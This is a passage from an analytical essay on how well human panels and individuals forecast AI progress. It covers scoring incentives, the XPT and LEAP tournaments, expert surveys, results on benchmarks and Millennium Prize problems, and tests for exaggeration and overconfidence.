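The AI specialists guessed that their colleagues were much more doubtful than those colleagues actually were. If Caviola and Saad had paid them only for matching the group, and they had acted on these guesses, their answers would have centered near 32%. The professional forecasters thought their colleagues were less doubtful than they were, so the same payment would have raised their answers. The groups were small, and only the AI specialists' error was statistically significant. Caviola and Saad suggest several causes, including professional pressure against voicing early dates, which would make such views seem rarer than they are. Participants may also not have accounted for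 who chooses to answer a survey about digital minds.

Caviola and Saad based people's pay partly on how accurately they guessed others' forecasts, but collected each person's own forecast separately, which removes most of the reason to distort it. XPT did the same for its questions about years after 2030. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI risk results with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, but only the predictions counted toward the reciprocal score. Goran could therefore have given 50% as his own forecast and predicted 20% for the others without lowering his score. The weakness of this design is that it encourages accurate personal forecasts only indirectly, by giving people a reason to study the question.

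### Does peer scoring measure accuracy?

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery whose prizes didn't depend on accuracy. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for those judged on outcomes, −0.52 for those judged against superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, those judged against superforecasters did slightly worse than those judged on outcomes.

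That is good evidence that people work harder when they expect someone to check them, but weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring on distant questions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the organizers scored the superforecasters against real outcomes, so the participants were predicting a group that had a reason to be right. In a panel on the year 2100, everyone is predicting people who are also predicting others. Karger and colleagues ran a closed version, in which two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged on a ranking that held up well in hindsight, but convergence by itself proves little, because forecasters are paid for agreeing whether or not the shared answer is correct.

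Skill at predicting peers seems to correlate with accuracy on short-term questions. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed more than 40 ways to identify good forecasters. As a group, measures based on closeness to the consensus ranked second, behind measures of past accuracy and ahead of measures of subject expertise.

In XPT, the people who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3%, but the five who best predicted others gave 0.24%. Among superforecasters, the figures were 0.38% and 0.088%. If skill at predicting peers indicates long-range accuracy, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. However, Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the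 experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their advantage may come from knowing each other's opinions, which is a different skill from predicting AI.

### XPT's paid and unpaid answers

After the tournament closed on October 31, 2022, its organizers sent participants a follow-up survey with no reward for accuracy and no teamwork. Removing the incentives appeared to have a large effect. Interpolating linearly between the superforecasters' tournament medians for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 43% chance of AGI by 2070. In the unpaid survey, their median for 2070 was 13%, with odds a fifth as high. The experts' median fell from about 62%, estimated the same way, to 25%.

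The definition of AGI had also changed. In the tournament, AGI would arrive when Nick Bostrom affirmed that it existed. The survey's definition was much harder to satisfy, since it required cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation of the world. The release of ChatGPT on November 30, early in the survey period, can't explain the fall, because it should have moved people toward earlier dates. The respondents also differed somewhat, as only about 30 of the 78 superforecasters behind the survey figure had answered the tournament question.

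One question had identical wording both times: whether world economic output will ever grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100.

| Group | Median in the tournament | Median in the unpaid survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI experts | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The superforecasters' answers hardly changed. This suggests that the new definition caused most of the fall in their AGI forecast, and that the incentives had little effect. The experts' answers fell, but comparing 5 people with 23 can't show why.

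People may still have been less careful without rewards. In the same unpaid survey, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.8% for "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as growth above 15% in a single year. They had given only 3% for such growth by 2100, which should be at least as likely because it includes the years up to 2070. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* also reports that about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. It is unclear whether payment would have removed these inconsistencies, because the tournament did not include the same pairs of questions.

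The rewards, including payment for predicting peers, can't alone explain why the superforecasters' own forecasts converged, because the AI experts faced the same rewards and their forecasts moved further apart. Over the tournament, the spread of answers about Bostrom's AGI fell by 42% among the superforecasters and roughly tripled among the AI experts, though there were only five experts.

The XPT's payments probably affected participants' effort more than their honesty. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000 for at least three hours of work a week over three or four months, with the amount depending on engagement and accuracy. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one participant recalled losing motivation as the work took longer than expected, including about 90 minutes on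 a single pandemic forecast. Another said the money and a sense of commitment kept them going to the end.

### Contests, reputation and publicity

Most public forecasters compete for attention instead of being graded by Brier score, and competition can reward forecasts that nobody believes. Suppose ten analysts all think a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and a magazine will give a prize to the one whose forecast turns out closest, drawing lots if there is a tie. If all ten say 20%, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. But an analyst who says 19% while the others say 20% wins outright if the milestone doesn't arrive, which they all think is 80% likely, so each has an incentive not to report 20%.

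The contest is stable when eight analysts say 0% and two say 100%. Each of the eight shares an 80% chance of winning with seven others, and each of the two shares a 20% chance with one other, so all ten have a 10% chance. An analyst who switched from 0% to 100% would have a chance of about 7%, one who switched from 100% to 0% would have about 9%, and one who switched to 20% would have no chance.

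All ten forecasters now look very overconfident, though their beliefs are identical and may be perfectly calibrated. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, prove a more general version of this result, in which forecasters want both a good score and to beat a rival. Such forecasters typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe, and a reader who takes those numbers at face value will mistake the effect of competition for overconfidence.

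The mean of the ten forecasts is still 20%, while the median is 0%. Strategic exaggeration can therefore make every individual forecast in a group inaccurate without changing the mean. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and colleagues that, when forecasters have both shared and private information, a simple average of strategic forecasts can even be more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Averages of honest forecasts tend to be too cautious, and exaggeration makes them more extreme.

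Contestants do plan their entries around winning. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results on the data science site Kaggle, modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The title of superforecaster is also a contest prize, which the tournament that created it gave to the top 2%. But each season had over 100 questions, so a lucky run of extreme answers was much less likely to succeed than in a contest with one question. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning.

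Concern for reputation can push forecasts away from the consensus or toward it. In 1999, the economists Laster, Bennett and Geoum modeled forecasters whose employers value the publicity of being right when others are wrong. In their model, forecasters who depend most on publicity move furthest from the consensus, even when everyone has the same information. The economists found this pattern in two decades of US growth forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in 2006 that forecasters can instead move toward the consensus when they mainly want to look well informed. An unusual forecast is more likely to be wrong and to make the forecaster look like a poor judge, so if the audience expects honesty, the forecaster has a reason to shade the forecast toward what everybody already thought.

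Publicity can distort what readers see even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose 200 people have median dates for AGI that form a bell curve around 2045, with a standard deviation of seven years, and reporters interview the five with the earliest dates. Those five dates will average around 2029. If half of the variance in people's dates comes from personal error and the rest from real differences in what they know, the best estimate of that average without the personal error is about 2037. The reporters have selected people whose errors, on average, made their dates too early. Interviewing the five people with the latest dates would create the opposite bias.

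### Who gains from which date

Predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon helps leaders of AI companies raise money and recruit. It can also hurt them, because a government that expects superintelligence in two years is more likely to regulate the people building it. Investors will also soon see whether a near-term prediction was right, a check that few other forecasters face. By Todd's count, company leaders have so far been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, less so than people who suspect them of exaggerating would usually expect.

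Advocates of AI safety attract attention and donations when danger seems close. Repeated false alarms would damage their credibility, but a forecast for 2100 doesn't carry that risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that XPT's strongest believers in AI risk were particularly extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The paper suggests that people look for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of an embarrassing correction falls. This is plausible, but honest forecasters could produce much the same pattern if they disagree with everyone else only about what happens once AI is far more capable.

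A sceptical academic has reasons to give late dates. Someone who has spent a decade explaining why current methods won't reach human-level intelligence would find an early arrival embarrassing, and in many departments it is safer to sound cautious than excited. If the AI specialists in Caviola and Saad's survey were holding back early dates among colleagues, conference talks would have made expert opinion seem more sceptical than it was. These pressures get less attention than a chief executive's interest in the share price, probably because they involve no obvious financial gain.

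A panelist whose answers appear only in an aggregate gains almost nothing by distorting them. The ESPAI respondents received $50 whatever they answered, so they had little reason to lie but also little reason to spend an hour on the question. LEAP's accuracy prizes encourage both honesty and effort on questions that resolve soon, though its disputed question about vote shares shows that such prizes are awkward to extend to outcomes that are hard to judge. Even an anonymous researcher may sincerely overrate a method their career depends on, and no payment rule will correct that.

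### Testing for a motive to exaggerate

A motive to exaggerate makes a forecast less informative, but it doesn't make the opposite forecast more likely to be right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the evidence inside a company supports AGI by 2030. Its chief executive would announce such a date 95% of the time if the evidence supported it, and 80% of the time if it didn't. After the announcement, the reader's probability should be:

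(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 34%

The chief executive's announcement provides almost no evidence. If someone with the same access but nothing to gain would make an unsupported announcement only 20% of the time, their announcement would raise the probability to 67%. Neither announcement lowers the probability below the starting 30%, so a reader who becomes more sceptical because a chief executive is optimistic has overcorrected. The executive's stated reasons, such as measured results that outsiders can check, should carry the same weight whoever gives them.

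A statement against the speaker's interest is much more informative. If the chief executive instead said that AGI would not arrive by 2030, the reader's probability should drop from 30% to about 10%. The same applies to revisions. The AI Futures Project had become famous for a scenario with 2027 in its title, yet at the end of 2025 its new model gave later dates than its old one. People who cared only about attention would have been unlikely to publish that result. Its publication makes their subsequent return to early dates more credible as a report of what they believe, though it doesn't show that the belief is correct. A long-standing sceptic who moved their date ten years earlier would deserve the same credit.

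Comparing private with public forecasts is a more direct test. If a company's leaders tell the public that AGI is three years away but sign fifteen-year leases on offices for human staff, their spending is better evidence of what they expect. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows a similar comparison, although it concerns the present rather than a forecast. The confidential estimate of the speedup from AI was close to the upper limit given in public, which we would not expect if the company were inflating its claims for outsiders. Anthropic also had a reason to give a low figure in public, since a higher one would have brought it closer to its own warning threshold.

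Forecasters who bet on their predictions can lose money by exaggerating, but how much a bet reveals about their beliefs depends on its terms. Someone who expects AGI to make money unimportant has no reason to accept a bet that pays them afterward, so the sceptic has to pay first. Suppose a sceptic gives a believer $1,000 at the end of 2026, and the believer must return $2,000, adjusted for inflation, if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035. If the believer can earn 4% a year above inflation, the $1,000 will have grown to about $1,423 by then, so the bet breaks even when the chance of no AGI is 1,423 ÷ 2,000, or 71%, rather than the 50% the terms seem to imply. Accepting the bet therefore shows only that the believer gives AGI at least a 29% chance by 2035, even if they have publicly said 80%.

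Refusing a bet reveals even less, because people turn bets down when they dislike risk, doubt that the other side will pay in nine years, or expect an argument over whether AGI has arrived. A public bet can also be cheap advertising for someone who earns far more from speaking fees than they could lose. Bets are most useful when they are large compared with what the forecaster gains from publicity and are offered at a series of different odds, because the odds at which the forecaster stops accepting show roughly what they believe.

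## Scoring individuals and panels against what happened

Once a milestone arrives or its deadline passes, readers can score the forecasts without guessing at the forecasters' motives. XPT, the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, provides the best comparison between groups of forecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes how the 169 participants performed.

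### Four surprises in AI

Three of the settled questions concerned the best AI score on a test: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). Another concerned the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

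| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, the number by which someone deciding which group to trust should multiply their odds in favor of the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply too:

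2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

(The product uses unrounded ratios.) By this calculation, the experts gave the four outcomes together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. A reader who was undecided beforehand would become more than 98% confident that the experts had the better view of AI.

The outcomes were not independent, though. Large language models produced all four, so anyone who underestimated in 2022 how fast these models would improve was likely to be wrong four times for the same reason. At the other extreme from independence, a single surprise could have decided all four outcomes, so that the other three happened whenever the least likely one, the Olympiad medal, did. Each group's probability for all four is then its probability for the medal. A middle case has two separate surprises, one about mathematics and one about general knowledge and reading.

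| Assumption | Experts' chance of all four | Superforecasters' chance of all four | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent outcomes | 0.20% | 0.003% | 65 |
| Two independent surprises | 2.2% | 0.17% | 13 |
| One common surprise | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

With a ratio of 3.7, the undecided reader would be only 79% confident in the experts. The true ratio is probably nearer to 3.7 than to 65, since much the same advances in training improved scores on all four tests. The institute also highlighted these results because they were surprising, and a comparison restricted to surprises favors whichever group gave more weight to unusual outcomes. The experts deserve some credit, but they too underestimated these outcomes, giving them an average probability of 24.6% against the superforecasters' 9.7%.

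### The median, the individual and the trend line

Over all 38 questions, the experts' lead disappears. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. One reason is that the experts were further off than the superforecasters on energy technology. Another is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and such questions barely distinguish between forecasters. For example, on XPT's still-open question about AGI by 2030, the superforecasters gave a probability of 1% and the domain experts 9%. If AGI arrives by then, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. They would need about 25 independent results like that to offset one 9-to-1 result against them.

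Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of that sample at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts also improved accuracy, by about one standard deviation over a typical participant. If scores follow a bell curve, the median would have beaten about 84% of participants. A reader in 2022 would have struggled to identify the people who did better than the median. Being a superforecaster, the obvious qualification, gave no clear advantage over being an expert in the subject.

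The institute compared the participants' forecasts with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Individuals did not beat either rule. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but the trend rule did just as well as the median. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly. Still, before departing from a panel's forecast, it is worth checking whether the panel has departed from the trend, and why.

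### One LEAP panelist against the rest

Benjamin Todd's forecasts can be compared with a panel's on the same questions. Todd published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he joined LEAP that August. In October 2026, he compared his answers with the other panelists' and with what happened. The table adds the panel medians that the Forecasting Research Institute published.

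| Question | Panel | Todd | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts: 75% in 2030 | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% in 2030 | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
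| Annualized AI revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | $225 billion for the leading companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

The forecasts failed most clearly on FrontierMath. AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than three years early. It also passed the 90% that Murphy and colleagues call saturation. Todd was more bullish than most of the panel but still forecast far too low a score for 2026.

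Todd's advantage was small compared with the error he shared with the panel, and taking a panel's median can't cancel an error that nearly everyone shares. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming test, the median expert's forecast was 39 percentage points below the score AI had already reached by the end of 2025, and Todd's was 30 points below it. Todd's figure for that score, 53%, is higher than the 33% that GPT-5.2 achieved, but the difference is only three problems in a set of 15.

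The question about software tasks had not closed when Todd wrote. METR's measurement in May had passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two medians. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, so the measured length had doubled within three weeks. Todd expected his forecast of 6 hours to be about right. His revenue forecast is the only one that may prove too optimistic, though the result could still fall within the range he gave.

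Panelists also underestimated AI use at work. Most expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Todd counts three of his own forecasts as within his stated ranges and two as misses that were much too slow. He attributes the errors partly to doubt in early 2025 about whether the previous year's faster progress would last. Many of his forecasts fell between the fast and slow trends, and the fast one continued.

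Todd graded his own forecasts, which is some reason for caution, but he submitted the LEAP forecasts before the outcomes were known. He also credits forecasters who were bolder than he was. He estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, and considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, even though critics thought it extreme. The scenario was slightly early overall, but its revenue figure was too low. It put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion by September 2026, while Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion.

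Company leaders also predicted developments modestly too early. Todd suggests that when a leader predicted a development within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. This rule of thumb is based on a period of rapid progress. Nobody has shown that it would have worked in a slower period, or that it works for predictions several years ahead, where a proportional delay would be much longer.

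### Mathematics

The largest miss by an expert panel concerns famous unsolved math problems. In ESPAI's 2024 round, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of the same rank as the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's unreleased Claude models, settled it on November 20, 2026. The proof is written entirely in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the team that maintains Lean confirmed it the next day, according to *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026).

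The median was therefore about 28 years too late on a forecast of roughly 30 years. An earlier result mostly answers the objection that a human guided the Riemann proof, while ESPAI asks what AI can do. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, coordinated by mathematicians who contributed no expertise in the subject. Critics replied that the solution depends on a specially designed outside force acting on the fluid, which they consider a loophole in the problem. The Clay Institute said the problem appeared to be solved.

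An early arrival doesn't by itself show that a median was wrong, because half of all milestones should arrive before a well-chosen median. But the researchers' earlier answers make bad luck a less convincing explanation. In the 2023 round, according to VentureBeat, they put solving a Millennium problem 27 years away, in 2050. A year later, after rapid progress, a new sample of researchers gave a slightly later date. Researchers in the 2023 round put theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal 22 years away, in 2045, and the Riemann proof also meets that lower standard.

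Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, 20% by 2030, and 60% by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many panelists with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore his remark or dismiss it as corporate talk. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

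Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although it was a competitor, OpenAI, that achieved the Navier–Stokes result, about 20 months after his remark. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the LEAP report, had treated the remark as the most important evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The medians for 2030 were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, so Mayland's odds for that year were more than two and a half times the panel's.

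Mayland's 2% for 2027 will probably score better than the panel's 10%, even though it looks like a poor forecast. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years after publication. Any solution recognized by the end of 2027 would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025. Mayland had read the rules and lowered his forecast almost to zero. The only prize awarded so far, for Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, took more than seven years. If recognition takes that long again, LEAP's question for 2030 will also resolve "no", and the panel will score better than Mayland even though he was right about the mathematics.

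Todd, who had given a 7% chance by December 2027, calls that forecast "woefully off". It was a poor forecast of what AI would do, but it will earn an excellent score if it was his answer to LEAP's question.

Two crowds on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were also unsure. In November 2025, forecasters on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next problem before humans do. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability…* (Metaculus, 2024) is about when AI will settle one of the problems alone. By June 2026, it had 17 forecasters, whose median was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. They were forecasting publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which adds a delay, though probably a shorter one than the nine years to their median date.

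### Panels that were close

Not every crowd has underestimated AI. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compared their medians with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
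| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, and the one for software repairs was too high. The crowd had some help, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organizers updated some of the reference figures several weeks after opening it. The crowd also forecast only one year ahead. But the contrast with LEAP is still sharp, because Todd, who was bullish by LEAP's standards, answered months later and expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

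The difference probably comes from who took part. The AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected HLMI, ESPAI's task-based version of human-level AI, by 2030. Most of those who worked in AI had done so for five years or less. A panel of people who follow AI closely and expect human-level AI soon can forecast next year's test scores well. This is a reason to choose panelists who follow the subject closely, but it doesn't support a general rule that panels are too slow.

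Even this crowd greatly underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey displaying an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion, but tripling that, as the more optimistic respondents would have done, still gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

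The first ESPAI survey also has a good reputation. In 2016 its 352 respondents estimated when AI would reach 32 specific achievements, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked their median dates in 2023 and judged them "just right" overall, with six achievements coming earlier than expected and six later. The respondents had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023 and to play poker at championship level in 2019, and Alexander dates both achievements to those years.

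The achievements that came earlier than forecast, however, mostly involved language, code or images, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The late ones included folding laundry and playing the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds. Alexander could also score only achievements that had happened or whose forecast dates had passed. The 2016 panel had expected theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, which was too far away to count against it then, but that date now looks about 40 years too late.

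AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and this time the panel did badly. Nine achievements had happened by the time Alexander wrote, all earlier than the panel had predicted. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, a program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the new panel expected this in 2027. Five more came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, although the panel had expected them to take four to ten years. There was almost no correlation between the order in which respondents expected the tasks to be achieved and the actual order.

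Alexander suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a task of medium difficulty, whatever year it is. Between 2016 and 2022, the panel's median date for a typical achievement became three years later, half the shift expected if forecasters had kept the same number of years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel did well partly because the numbers its members habitually pick happened to fit the following seven years, and it would be a mistake to cite that success as evidence for the panel's dates in later rounds.

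Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd finds none. This is a success for people who warned against inferring economic change from test scores. But it does little to show which forecasters are better, because optimists and sceptics mostly agreed and the no-change rule would have made the same prediction.

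### Earlier contests

Forecasters were already underestimating AI's test scores before ChatGPT. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark results for each of the next four years. For June 2022 they expected a best score of about 13% on MATH, but the actual score was about 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the actual score was about 68%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering. Steinhardt said he had expected even less progress in mathematics than the forecasters had.

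A larger tournament gave a more mixed result. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, commissioned 111 questions about AI on Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the crowd's forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, less clearly, economic indicators.

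Some of those other measures had little to do with AI. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The crowd also struggled with these questions overall. About 70% of its forecasts were better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, but its average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of that kind on the site. Accuracy did not clearly fall as the horizon lengthened from under a year to about two years, but forecasts about 2050 look much further ahead.

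### From short-range scores to long-range forecasts

The settled questions provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's task lengths and the revenue figures all rose because the same few companies built better models between 2025 and 2026. A forecaster's results on every row of Todd's table therefore depend on whether they expected that improvement, much as in XPT, and a slower period might reverse the ranking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It adds that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so they can test two-year forecasts but not twenty-year ones.

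Predicting benchmark scores accurately also doesn't settle what those scores imply about human-level AI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight lead was not significant. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect identical scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. The disagreement between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil is largely about how much can be inferred from such scores, so no FrontierMath result can resolve it. Revenue, which grew faster than either group in the survey expected, at least measures something customers will pay for.

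Judging individual forecasters by the ones who get praised is another source of error. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for that forecast, but luck can also produce an impressive record. If 500 people each make five bold predictions, and each prediction has a one-in-four chance of coming true, about eight people will get at least four right by luck alone, and those eight are the ones readers will hear about.

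The remedy is to score everything a person predicted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, tries to do this for prominent public claims. By September 2026 it had settled five, of which only the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

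The ledger and Todd treat lateness differently, which may partly explain why this result seems to contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly early. If a leader predicts something within six months and it happens after twelve, the ledger records a miss, while Todd records a small error. The ledger also collects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average. Five cases are too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, but they include failures that a list of successful forecasters would leave out.

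XPT's organizers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by their scores on the settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The experts' better results on the four AI questions therefore give little reason to prefer their 3% chance of human extinction from AI to the superforecasters' 0.4%. The lack of correlation is also weak evidence, because 38 questions, many with predictable answers, measure a person's skill only roughly.

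Very few forecasts have run for long enough to test directly whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. In 2023 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored political forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where expertise had given no advantage at short range. This is modest support for trusting a long-range forecaster who has done well on shorter questions about the same subject. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose outcomes that change slowly and rarely, whereas AI has recently changed quickly and often.

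## Testing for overconfidence

A forecaster can have a better record than a panel and still claim more certainty than that record supports. People call this overconfidence, but they use the word for three errors: giving a range of years that is too narrow, stating a probability too close to 0% or 100%, and overestimating one's own skill.

These errors don't always occur together. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own performance while believing that others did better. They argue that this happens because people know little about how they did and even less about how everyone else did, so both guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand. Suppose the students in a class each expect to get five out of ten quiz answers right, but the quiz is so hard that everyone gets two. A student who senses that it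 went badly might guess three for herself and four for the others, which overestimates her score but underestimates her rank.

Predicting technology decades ahead is hard, so forecasters may be sincerely modest about their ability and still give ranges that are far too narrow. They may also think highly of their ability and give ranges that are too wide. A forecast such as "2029 to 2034, with 90% confidence" makes a claim about the world, which events can contradict, but no claim about the forecaster's skill. Measuring how good forecasters think they are would require asking them to predict their own scores or ranks.

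A forecaster can disagree with a panel without being overconfident. Suppose a panel's median for some technology is 2050. Ivan has the same median and is 90% sure of a date between 2046 and 2054. Hana's median is 2030, but her 90% range is 2027 to 2070. If the technology arrives in 2040, both medians are wrong by ten years, but only Hana's range includes the date.

### Counting hits

Testing someone's 90% ranges means counting how many contain the true answer, using only questions whose answers are now known. About nine in ten should. The same test works for events that a person called 90% likely, about nine in ten of which should have happened.

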